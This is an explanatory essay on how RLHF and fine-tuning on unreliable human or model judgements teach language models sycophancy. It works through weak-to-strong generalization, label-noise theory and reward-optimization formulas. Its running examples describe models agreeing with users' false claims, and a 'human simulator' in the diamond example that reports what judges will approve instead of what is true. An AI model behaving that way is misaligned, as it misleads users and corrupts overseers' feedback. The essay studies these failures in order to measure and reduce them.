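# How stronger models inherit and amplify sycophancy and bias from unreliable feedback

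## Learning from a supervisor who makes mistakes

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust its behaviour using judgements of its answers. People make many of these judgements, and other models make some. When a judge knows less about a question than the model does, some judgements will be wrong, and training treats them the same as the right ones. One possible result is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a view the user has stated or implied even though that view is wrong or poorly judged.

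Suppose a user writes that there is no gravity on the International Space Station and asks a chatbot for a comment. The chatbot produces two replies. One corrects the user, explaining that gravity at that height is nearly as strong as on the ground, and that the astronauts float because they and the station are falling around the Earth together. The other agrees with the user in a fluent paragraph about weightlessness. A paid rater who can't look this up picks the reply that agrees. The developer trains the model on that choice and thousands like it, and agreeable replies become a little more likely. Yet the same model might well have answered correctly if someone had just asked whether there is gravity on the station.

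The exchange is invented, but the claim about gravity comes from a list of 266 misconceptions assembled for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The paper used the list to give raters this kind of choice, and they sometimes preferred the agreeing reply.

The rater in this story is a weak supervisor, meaning a person or smaller model whose judgements train a more capable model, the student. A weak label is a judgement that is used as a training target and may be wrong. Whether a supervisor is weak depends on the question, since a rater who knows little about orbits may be an excellent judge of politeness. A student can end up more accurate than its supervisor, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization, because it had already learned a good deal about subjects such as gravity before training on the rater's judgements. It can also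 learn from those judgements that agreeing with the user is part of the task.

### Two ways of training on judgements

The simpler route is fine-tuning on labels. The supervisor answers each training question, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the supervisor's answer becomes more probable. The usual loss for one example is

loss = −log p(label | question),

which is close to zero when the model gives the label a high probability and grows as that probability shrinks. Truth does not enter the formula. If the supervisor has marked the gravity claim "true", the loss falls as the model puts more probability on "true". Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, took this route at OpenAI when they fine-tuned large models on the labels of small ones, and their students usually beat their supervisors.

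Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts another model between the supervisor and the student. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the standard recipe with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and a team of 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. About 13,000 prompts went into this step.
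2. The contractors ranked several of the model's replies to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. Records of which reply a rater preferred are preference data. From these the researchers trained a reward model, which gives any reply a score.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

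A common way to fit the reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write as

P(reply A preferred to reply B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t),

where r is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. If raters choose the agreeing reply over the correcting one in 60% of comparisons, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points in favour of agreement. The reward model has a single score for everything raters like, with no separate entry for being right.

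The last step maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

expected r − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities over replies have moved from the old model's. A larger β weakens the penalty for moving. Adjusting β is one way to set the optimization pressure, which is how strongly training or selection favours high-scoring replies over what the model would have said before. Best-of-N sampling is another way, and it needs no further training. It draws N replies and returns the one with the highest score, so a larger N means more pressure.

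Raters therefore influence the student less directly in RLHF than in fine-tuning. Their ranking mistakes reach it only through the reward model, which may smooth out some of them. But the reward model applies any tendency it does pick up to every prompt in the last step, including prompts no rater saw. Developers can collect fresh comparisons on the newer model's replies. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons came from models at the earlier, fine-tuned stage.

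Training methods have since become more varied. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. If the checker is correct, those tasks don't have the problem of a weak supervisor. Direct preference optimization, which the book also covers, adjusts the language model on the preference data without fitting a separate reward model, but it still depends on what raters chose. Raters can also be AI models. Sharma and colleagues report that the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data from a model judge may carry over that judge's biases.

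### Telling sycophancy from ignorance

A model that agrees there is no gravity on the space station may be deferring to the user, or it may have the same misconception. Asking the question with and without the user's opinion can distinguish the two. The model is being sycophantic if it answers correctly only when the opinion is left out.

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave Google's Flan-PaLM models 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, and asked the models whether they agreed. When the prompt stated no opinion, every model except the smallest rejected the sums close to 100% of the time. When the prompt came from a self-described professor of mathematics who agreed with the false sum, the models tended to switch to agreeing, which weak arithmetic can't explain.

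On harder questions, it matters more which questions are counted. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly when they are asked neutrally, but only 50 of those 80 when the user asserts a wrong answer. The sycophancy rate is 30/80, or 37.5%, because the 20 questions the model missed from the start are excluded. A correct answer can also be a lucky guess, so *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps a multiple-choice question only if the model answers it correctly both before and after the options are swapped.

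Some models abandon a correct answer without adopting the user's wrong one. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) therefore allows "uncertain" as an answer and distinguishes a change from correct to wrong, which fits sycophancy, from a change from correct to uncertain. Without that distinction, a remedy that only made a model evasive could appear to have fixed its sycophancy.

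Sharma and colleagues use "sycophancy" for any unwanted seeking of human approval, while *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreement with a false claim and exaggerated praise of the user as different behaviours. Of the two, only agreement turns a right answer into a wrong one. Some deference is sensible, because a user who objects is sometimes right, and a model that is unsure of its answer has reason to count the objection as evidence. Sycophancy is clearest when the model had good grounds for its answer and the user gave no reason to change it.

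### Random and systematic errors

A labelling mistake is a random error if nothing in the input predicts it, and a systematic error if it follows a pattern in the input that a model can learn.

Imagine a careless rater and a deferential rater who each judge 1,000 pairs of replies and get 800 right. The careless rater's 200 mistakes are random. The deferential rater's 200 mistakes are exactly the pairs in which one reply agrees with a mistaken user. Their labels are equally accurate but teach different things. A student that always picks the better reply will match 80% of the labels from either rater. With the careless rater, no rule about the input can be expected to do better on new pairs. With the deferential rater, a student can match every label by picking the reply that agrees with a mistaken user whenever there is one, and the better reply otherwise. Training pushes the student towards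 that rule, and the accuracy of the labels doesn't reveal the problem. In a small-scale version of this problem, Burns and colleagues found that sets of labels with equal accuracy but different patterns of error produced very different students.

Whether an error is systematic depends partly on the student model. If a rater always errs on questions about orbital mechanics, those errors are effectively noise to a model that cannot distinguish orbital mechanics from other physics, but a more capable model can detect the pattern. The more capable model is also better at physics, so it can more easily learn both the correct answers and the rater's errors. General reasoning alone is not enough to predict which it will learn.

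A student can also go wrong when every label is correct, by learning a spurious cue, which is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. If the better reply in each pair is also the longer one, the student may learn to prefer longer replies. The mistake appears only later, on a question where the shorter reply is better.

### How much of the gap the student closes

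Burns and colleagues measure the student's gain over its supervisor with the performance gap recovered (PGR). They calculate it from the accuracies of three models on the same test: the weak supervisor, a student trained on the supervisor's labels, and an identical student trained on correct labels, whose accuracy serves as the ceiling.

PGR = (student on weak labels − supervisor) / (student on correct labels − supervisor)

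If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5, so the student has closed half the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling. A PGR of 1 means the student reaches the ceiling despite the errors in its labels, 0 means it only matches its supervisor, and a negative value means it does worse. Measuring the ceiling requires correct labels, so experimenters use tasks where they have the answers and withhold them from the student.

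They also report student-supervisor agreement, the share of test items on which the two give the same answer. If they agree on every item, PGR is 0. Otherwise, students with the same PGR can behave quite differently. On 100 yes-or-no questions, the student in the example could reach 70% accuracy by keeping all 60 of the supervisor's right answers and correcting 10 of its 40 mistakes, in which case the two agree on 90 items. It could also reach 70% by correcting 20 mistakes and making 10 new ones, in which case they agree on only 70 items.

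PGR can also hide a growing bias. Suppose the user states a wrong answer in 20 of the 100 questions. The supervisor agrees with the user in 10 of them and makes 30 mistakes on the other 80 questions. The student agrees with the user in 15 and makes 15 mistakes on the other 80. Accuracy has risen from 60% to 70% and PGR is still 0.5, but the student agrees with mistaken users 50% more often than the supervisor did.

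### Correction, copying and amplification

Whether a student corrects, copies, or amplifies a particular bias should therefore be measured by how often it gives the biased answer, rather than by its average accuracy. The student corrects the bias if it gives that answer less often than it appears in the labels, and copies the bias if it gives it about as often. It amplifies the bias if its rate after training is higher than a stated baseline, which can be the rate in the labels, in the supervisor's answers, or in the model's own answers before training.

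The error rate in the labels can differ from the supervisor's error rate on the test. Developers may filter the labels before use, or the supervisor may do better on the training questions than on the test questions. The invented figures below give the share of test cases in which the answer agrees with a user's wrong view. The figure for the labels instead gives the share of similar cases in the training data in which the label agrees with the user's wrong view.

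| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 20% | 50% |
| Weak labels | 40% | 30% |
| Supervisor on the test questions | 45% | 35% |
| Student after training | 35% | 40% |

Training raised Student A's rate of sycophancy to 35%, which is amplification relative to the model before training. That rate is still lower than the rate in the labels and the supervisor's own rate, so someone who looked only at those would report that the student had corrected part of the error. Training lowered Student B's rate from 50% to 40%, but Student B still shows the bias more often than the labels or the supervisor. Each student amplified the bias relative to one baseline and reduced it relative to another, so a claim of amplification means little without a stated baseline.

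Shapira and colleagues use the model before preference training as their baseline. This suits RLHF because a preference label records a choice between two replies rather than an answer. If raters pick the agreeing reply in 55 of 100 comparisons, that does not set a target of 55% agreement, and strong optimization may move the model far from that figure.

Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to select replies by best-of-N sampling. This reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they tracked, compared with no selection. But the selected replies were still more sycophantic than those chosen with the same reward model after the researchers added a request for truthful answers to its input.

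### Learning to predict the judge

A student that repeats its supervisor's mistakes may have learned a few bad rules, such as "agree with the user". It may also have learned a more general strategy of predicting what the supervisor would say. The Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls a model that does this a human simulator.

Their example is an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part of it predicts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions. The developers add a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, and train it on answers from people who watched the video. If a thief tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after it is stolen, the system must represent the tampering in some form to predict the picture correctly. A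 reporter that translates this information into plain language, called a "direct translator", answers that the diamond is gone. A "human simulator" answers that the diamond is there, because it works out what a person watching the video would believe.

If the people who label the training videos make no mistakes, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, so training does not favour either. When the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator matches the label and the direct translator does not. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside because they thought the problem serious enough without them, but mistakes are normal when the supervisor is weak.

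Human simulation overlaps with sycophancy, but a sycophantic model agrees with the user, while a human simulator gives the answers it predicts the judge will approve. In the space-station example, the judge was not the user. If judges like agreement, predicting what they will approve produces sycophancy. If they are strict fact-checkers, the simulator will contradict users freely but still repeat the fact-checkers' mistakes.

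The diamond story is a worst-case argument and does not show how often training produces such a model. Burns and colleagues give the main reason for hope, which is that a capable student already represents many tasks well internally. The labels only need to draw out that representation, and they can do so even when some are wrong. Burns and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in their evidence. A large model may have no existing representation of a much smaller model's errors, which would make them hard to imitate. But language models learn from text full of human errors, so future models will probably represent those errors well. Experiments with small models as supervisors could therefore make the human simulator look less likely than it is.

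## Theory: which labelling errors a student corrects and which it learns

Suppose a student learns from a rater's labels on 100 yes-or-no questions. In each prompt the user states an answer, which is right on 80 questions and wrong on 20. The student could fit most of the labels either by telling the truth or by agreeing with the user. Both rules give the same answer on the 80 questions where the user is right, so only the labels on the other 20 can favour one rule over the other.

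Suppose a rater always sides with the user, and 80 of its 100 labels are correct. Agreeing with the user matches all 100 labels, while telling the truth matches only 80, so training favours agreement and the student ends up agreeing with every mistaken user.

Suppose a careless rater mislabels a random 20 of 100 questions. Telling the truth matches 80 of the labels. Agreeing with the user matches only about 68, made up of 64 of the 80 questions where the user is right and 4 of the 20 where the user is wrong, because on those 4 the rater makes the same mistake. Training therefore favours the truth, and the student can reach 100% accuracy.

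Now suppose a rater labels correctly whenever the user is right, but sides with the user in a random 60% of the 20 mistaken cases. Twelve labels are then wrong, and the labels are 88% accurate. The fine-tuning loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the proportions in the labels, so the student learns to give a mistaken user's answer a probability of 60%. If it then gives its most probable answer, it agrees with the user in all 20 cases, and its accuracy is 80%, lower than that of its labels. If the rater had sided with the user in 40% of the mistaken cases, the same student would have corrected all eight wrong labels.

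| Rater | Accuracy of labels | Labels that "agree" fits | Labels that "tell the truth" fits | Student agrees with mistaken users | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sides with the user | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% |
| Errs at random on 20% | 80% | about 68 | 80 | 0 of 20 | 100% |
| Sides with 60% of mistaken users | 88% | 92 | 88 | 20 of 20 | 80% |
| Sides with 40% of mistaken users | 92% | 88 | 92 | 0 of 20 | 100% |

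These results rest on some strong assumptions. The 100 questions stand for a much larger set with the same proportions, so the student learns rates instead of memorizing individual labels. The student must know the answers to treat mistaken users differently from correct ones. It also always gives its most probable answer. A student that sampled from its probabilities would side with 60% of mistaken users, copying the bias in the labels without amplifying it. Many chatbots fall between the two, because developers often sharpen a model's probabilities before sampling. If the sharpening squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, 60% becomes 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%.

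*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives the general condition behind the table. It defines label errors as class-preserving if, for every input, the most probable label is the same with the errors as without them. It proves that under such errors a classifier is optimal for the noisy labels if and only if it is optimal for the correct labels. Random errors on 20% of the questions meet this condition, and so does siding with 40% of mistaken users. Siding with 60% of them does not, even though it produces only 12 wrong labels, compared with the careless rater's 20.

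When a question has more than two possible answers, the effect of labelling errors also depends on how they are spread across the wrong answers. For errors whose rate depends on the correct class, *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) finds that the error rate at which a student starts learning the mistakes depends on how many wrong classes share them, not on the total number of classes. Suppose a rater is wrong on 60% of four-option questions. If the mistakes are spread evenly, the right option gets 40% of the labels and each wrong option gets 20%, so the student still learns the right one. If the mistakes all favour the option the user named, as happens when the rater defers to users, that option gets 60% of the labels and the student learns it instead.

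### Earlier work on bias amplification

Researchers had already found this effect in image classification. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to describe who is doing what in a photograph. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking images in the training set, but in only 16% of the model's predictions. The model outputs the highest-scoring description of each image, so when the person's gender is unclear, it can pick the more common answer every time instead of about two-thirds of the time, as in the training images.

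The skew towards the more common gender grew by an average of 5 percentage points across all the activities studied, and by 7.2 points for activities that were already more than 70% one gender. For example, men made up 87.8% of the people "tuning" something in the training images and 100% in the predictions. However, fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by adjusting the predictions to keep their overall proportions close to those in the training labels. This raised the share of men in the cooking predictions to 20%. For the rater who sides with 60% of mistaken users, a perfect version of this correction would reduce the student's sycophantic answers from 20 to 12. It could not reduce them below 12, because it only matches the proportions in the labels, which are themselves wrong.

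Better training does not remove this kind of amplification. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) analyses the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes overall on two classes whose features follow bell curves. It shows that this classifier over-predicts the more common class, and does so more when the classes are harder to separate. For example, suppose there is a single feature and 60% of cases belong to the more common class. If the two classes' average values are three standard deviations apart, the classifier predicts the more common class in 60% of cases. This rises to about 68% when the averages are one standard deviation apart, and about 80% when they are half a standard deviation apart.

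In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) built a simple image task in which they could control the bias in the training data. Amplification appeared mainly when a model could recognize an image's group more easily than the class it was supposed to predict. The strength of amplification also correlated with the model's accuracy, capacity and overconfidence and with the amount of training data, and it varied considerably during training. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) describes the effect mathematically. In this theory, the effect of the number of parameters depends on regularization (a penalty that keeps parameters small), group imbalance and label noise, so a larger model is not necessarily more biased.

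Sycophancy seems to fit the condition that Hall and colleagues identified, because the user's opinion is in the prompt but the student has to work out the right answer.

### When the student is unsure who is right

The example so far gave the student full knowledge of the answers. Suppose instead that it can only assign a probability q to the user being wrong, and that these probabilities are accurate. The rater labels correctly when the user is right, and sides with a share s of mistaken users. The label then contradicts the user with probability q(1 − s), so a student that gives its most probable answer contradicts the user only if

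q(1 − s) > 1/2, which means q > 1/(2(1 − s)).

A perfect rater never sides with a mistaken user (s = 0), so the student contradicts the user whenever the user is more likely wrong than right. If the rater sides with 40% of mistaken users (s = 0.4), the student contradicts the user only when q, the probability that the user is wrong, is above 83%. If s is one half or more, the student never contradicts the user, however high q is.

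This qualifies the good result in the last row of the table. Labels that side with 40% of mistaken users do no harm on questions the student can answer reliably. But on a question where q is 70%, a student trained on these labels agrees with the user, whereas one trained on correct labels would contradict the user. A student that cannot answer any of the questions can learn only that 88 of the 100 labels match the user's opinion, so it agrees with every user, including the 20 who are wrong.

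Random errors don't change how willing the student is to contradict users, whereas a rater's deference makes it more cautious. If the user is wrong with probability q and the rater errs at random on 20% of questions, the label contradicts the user with probability 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q). This exceeds one half exactly when q does, so the threshold is the same as with correct labels. The formula for the deferential rater assumes that it defers equally often on easy and hard questions. Real raters probably defer more on hard ones, where the student is also less sure, and that would make the student even more cautious.

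### Errors that are costly to copy

A student may also be unable to reproduce its supervisor's errors without getting other labels wrong. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows how this can lead the student to correct the errors even when they are not random, since the supervisor in the paper is a fixed rule or model that always gives the same input the same label.

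The argument depends on neighbouring examples, which for text could be paraphrases. Suppose the supervisor has mislabelled a film review but labels most paraphrases of it correctly. A student that gives the same answer for the review and its paraphrases can match the wrong label only by disagreeing with most of the others. Training therefore pushes it towards the correct answer for the review as well as the paraphrases.

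Within each true class, and provided that the student fits the labels reasonably well, Lang and colleagues prove that

student's true error ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αρ/(1 − 2α).

Here α is the supervisor's error rate, which must be below one half. The student disagrees with the labels at rate d, and ρ is the share of inputs on which it treats neighbours differently. The quantity c measures how well neighbours connect the correctly and wrongly labelled inputs. Roughly, if a set contains a given share of the correctly labelled inputs, its neighbours must include at least c times that share of the wrongly labelled inputs.

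If c and ρ are both 0, the bound is d + α, which adds the two kinds of disagreement and allows for no correction. If α and d are both 20%, c is 0.9 and ρ is 0, the bound is 13%, so the student must be more accurate than its supervisor.

Lang and colleagues tested this on IMDb film reviews with a deliberately crude supervisor. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and skipped the rest. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into vectors. Among the reviews the rule covered, it mislabelled 11% of the negative ones, while the student mislabelled 4%. On the positive ones, the rule erred on 33% and the student on 35%. Both student figures are the worst of five training runs. The estimates of c were 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive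 ones. The same student can thus correct its supervisor's errors in one class and keep them in another.

The choice of student matters as much as the labels. Lang and colleagues consider film reviews labelled by whether they contain "incredible" or "horrible". They point out that a classifier which only counts words could match every label by putting all its weight on those two words, and would learn nothing else about the reviews.

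For a language model, the user's stated opinion may be as easy to use as those two words are for the word counter. Suppose a user claims that there is no gravity on the space station, and the label endorses the claim. Paraphrases of the prompt still contain the claim, so a rater who always defers to the user endorses them too, and the wrong label has few correctly labelled neighbours. The same question without the opinion would get a correct label, but a student that has learned to agree with users answers the two versions differently, and so matches both labels without penalty.

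### How disagreement relates to the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a number on the student's improvement. They measure error as the average squared difference between two sets of answers, and call the student's error on the supervisor's labels its misfit. Their main theorem is

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

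If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3. A student that matches its supervisor perfectly has a misfit of 0, so the theorem guarantees only that its error is no higher than the supervisor's.

The proof treats every possible way of answering as a point, with the average squared difference between two of them as the squared distance. Training moves the student to the reachable point nearest the supervisor. The theorem assumes that the truth is also reachable and that the set of reachable points is convex, meaning that it includes every weighted average of its members. The lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, and rearranging gives the theorem.

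The convexity assumption holds if training adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network. A second theorem allows for finite training data and a student that can match the true function closely but not exactly, though this adds error terms. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the misfit.

A smaller squared error doesn't guarantee less sycophancy, however. In the earlier example, the rater sides with 60% of mistaken users, so 12 of the 100 labels are wrong. If each wrong label counts as a squared error of 1, the labels' average error is 0.12. The student puts a probability of 0.6 on the user's wrong answer in 20 cases, so its average error is 0.2 × 0.6², or 0.072. Its misfit is 0.048, and the theorem holds exactly, because 0.072 = 0.12 − 0.048. By this measure, the student's error is 40% lower than that of its labels. But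 if the student gives its most probable answer, which is what users would see, it agrees with all 20 mistaken users, whereas the labels agreed with 12.

### Errors the student can represent

Disagreement with the supervisor can also be the student's own failure, if the truth lies outside what the student can represent. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, account for this by splitting the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent and a part it cannot. For a student fitted by least squares to unlimited data,

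supervisor's error = representable part + unrepresentable part

student's error = A + representable part,

where A is the error the student would have made after training on correct labels. The student filters out the unrepresentable part and inherits the rest in full. It beats its supervisor only if the part it filters out is larger than A.

Li and Cai illustrate this with two supervisors that each have an average squared error of 5, made up of a large component of 4 and a small one of 1. The student's A is 2, which is the error it would have if trained on correct labels. If the student can represent only the small component, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than its supervisor's. If it can represent only the large component, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher than its supervisor's.

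Deference to the user is an extreme case of an error that a student can represent, because any model that can read an opinion in a prompt can probably represent the rule of agreeing with it. Random errors are at the other extreme, since no student can represent them.

This matters for choosing among supervisors. Li and Cai prove that, excluding the unavoidable error A, weighting supervisors by their own errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting. In a simulated group of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 with unstructured errors and 0.34 with structured ones. They leave open how often this happens with real supervisors.

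An error in the labels can even help if it offsets a fault in the student. Li and Cai give the example of a heavily regularized student that learns only half of any value it is shown. If the true value is 1, the student learns 0.5 from correct labels and 1 from incorrect labels of 2.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the rate at which error falls as training data grow. The supervisor and the student each fit a regularized linear model on randomly chosen features. The supervisor's error consists of variance, which comes from its particular training sample, and bias, which remains after averaging over samples. If variance dominates and the supervisor is not optimally tuned, a well-chosen student can always improve on the supervisor's rate. If bias dominates, the student can do so only in some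 settings. In the most favourable cases, the student reaches the best possible rate even though the supervisor's error never shrinks to zero.

But if the supervisor was already optimally tuned, the student cannot improve the rate. This roughly matches the contrast between random and systematic error, though the bias Wu and colleagues describe comes from how the supervisor was fitted, not from a tendency to defer to anyone.

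### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

Before training on a rater's labels, a developer often cannot tell which kind of error the rater makes without knowing some correct answers. If the rater sides with the user on all 100 questions, for example, a perfect rater would produce the same labels if the user were right every time. The student's own answers to neutral versions of the questions would offer a clue, but they can also be wrong.

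Even much simpler errors can leave the truth undetermined. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) considers errors whose rate depends only on the correct answer, and assumes that the developer knows how common each answer is but not the error rates. Even with unlimited noisy data, the developer can then determine the best classifier only if there are two possible answers and they are equally common.

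Li and Cai prove a similar limit for weak supervisors. They describe two worlds in which the inputs, both supervisors' answers and the resulting students are identical, and only the truth differs. In one world, a student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a higher squared error than that supervisor (4.25 against 3.25). In the other, the student's error is lower (8.25 against 11.25). Any procedure for deciding whether such training helps must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, however much unlabelled data it uses and however many trial students it trains.

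Adding more raters and comparing their labels doesn't remove the problem, because disagreements reveal only where the raters' errors differ. If five raters always sided with the user, they would agree on every label, and the comparison wouldn't detect the error they share.

A modest number of correct labels can help a great deal. To choose how much weight to give each of m supervisors, Li and Cai's method needs n correct labels to keep the expected extra error below

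v²(m − 1)/n,

where v² is a bound on the average squared value of those labels. With three supervisors and 200 correct labels, the limit is 1% of v². The size of the student's representation does not appear in the formula.

Li and Cai add that randomly chosen questions may miss rare cases. If the user is mistaken in only 1% of prompts, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them, which would leave the developer with 100 correct labels but no information about sycophancy.

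### Beyond linear students and squared error

Li and Cai's formulas cover students whose output depends linearly on the labels, such as a linear layer trained on top of a frozen network. Fine-tuning a whole language model changes its internal representations, so an error that the student could not represent at the start may become representable during training. Developers also routinely retune the settings for each set of labels, which breaks the linearity. All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data.

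A model's starting point also affects what it learns from the labels. Li and Cai's main formulas describe a learner that starts from zero, whereas a pretrained model already has answers, and training on a small set of labels may change few of them. The model could therefore keep contradicting mistaken users if it did so before training, or keep any sycophancy it had already learned, for example from text in which people often agree with each other.

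These results all concern students that imitate labels. In the example, the rater who sides with 40% of mistaken users is harmless to a student that knows the answers, because the correct answer is still the more common label on every question. But in RLHF, a small bias towards agreement in the reward model's scores can matter even when most raters prefer the truth.

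## Theory: how optimizing a learned reward increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out whether optimizing a learned reward raises or lowers a student's rate of agreement, by how much, and which patterns in the raters' choices cause the change.

### How scores change the model's probabilities

RLHF maximizes the expected score minus the penalty (1/β) × KL. If training could give the model any probabilities at all, the best ones for a given prompt would be

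new probability of a reply = original probability × e^(β × score) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If one reply scores a point more than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e^β. At β = 0 nothing changes, and as β grows, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring replies.

Many papers instead use β as the weight on the KL penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. A β of 0.1 in their notation is a β of 10 here.

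Suppose a user makes a false claim, and the original model agrees with it 30% of the time. Raters who compare an agreeing reply with a correcting one choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time, whichever two replies they see. Under the Bradley–Terry model, every agreeing reply therefore scores about 0.405 points higher than every correcting one. Since e^0.405 is about 1.5, optimization multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. The original odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so they rise to 0.64 at β = 1 (39% agreement) and to 3.25 at β = 5 (76% agreement).

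If the raters had instead chosen the correcting reply 60% of the time, the odds of agreement would have shrunk by the same factor, and the model would have agreed 22% of the time at β = 1 and 5% at β = 5.

A model that almost never agrees with a false claim before RLHF changes little under moderate optimization pressure. The table applies the same 60% preference to three models with different starting rates of agreement.

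| Agreement before RLHF | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 49% | 76% | 96% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 7.1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 5.5% |

Reweighting can only increase the share of replies that the model already gives, and a model that is nearly certain of its answer gives very few agreeing replies. Shapira and colleagues conclude that such confidence effectively eliminates the amplification. The table supports this at low β, but a high enough β can make agreeing replies common even if they start out very rare.

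The model must also stay confident after the user states an opinion. A model might answer the neutral question correctly 99% of the time but still give in to 30% of mistaken users, and the top row of the table would then apply to it.

### When replies of the same kind get different scores

Real replies vary in tone, length and detail, so agreeing replies don't all get the same score. Theorem 1 in the paper covers this. Let g be 1 for a reply that agrees with the false claim and 0 for any other reply, so that the average of g is the agreement rate. Then

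change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(β × score)) / Z,

where the covariance is over the original model's replies.

Optimization multiplies each reply's probability by a weight, e^(β × score)/Z, and these weights average 1 over the original model's replies. The new average of g is the average of g × weight over those same replies. Because the average weight is 1, the old average of g equals the average of g multiplied by the average weight. The new average minus the old is therefore the covariance of g and the weight, so agreement rises exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average weight than the others.

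The proof holds for any feature of a reply, so g could stand for flattery or length instead of agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to biases that come from the rater's state, and describes the work of Shapira and colleagues as concurrent and independent.

Because g is either 0 or 1, the formula simplifies. If the original model agrees with probability p,

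change in agreement = p(1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z,

where M₁ is the average of e^(β × score) among the agreeing replies and M₀ is the same average among the others. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.21 when the model agrees 30% of the time but only about 0.01 when it agrees 1% of the time, which is why a confident model moves so little. Equivalently, optimization multiplies the odds of agreement by M₁/M₀, and in the 60% example this ratio is 1.5^β.

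When β is small, e^(β × score) is close to 1 + β × score, and the change is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing replies − average score of the others).

In the example, the approximation gives 8.5 percentage points at β = 1, close to the exact 9.1. By Theorem 2, if agreeing replies score higher on average, optimization increases agreement over some range of low pressure.

Under stronger optimization, average scores can be a poor guide to whether agreement will rise, because the exponential gives a few very high scores most of the weight. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing reply scores 1, while correcting replies usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. Suppose 5% of correcting replies score 4 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.2. A model that starts at 30% agreement rises to 35% at β = 0.5, but falls to 24% at β = 1 and 2%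 at β = 2. Similarly, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can increase sycophancy even when corrections score higher on average.

### Selecting the best of several replies

Theorem 3 gives the effect of best-of-N sampling as

change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the original model's replies that score no higher than the reply in question. With N = 4, selection makes a reply near the top of the ranking about four times as likely as before, and one in the middle half as likely, since 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5.

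Best-of-N depends only on how the replies rank, so the size of the gap between their scores doesn't matter. In the 60% example, every agreeing reply outscores every correcting one, so best-of-N returns an agreeing reply whenever at least one of the N replies agrees. The chance of this is 1 − 0.7^N, which is 51% for N = 2, 76% for N = 4 and 99.7% for N = 16.

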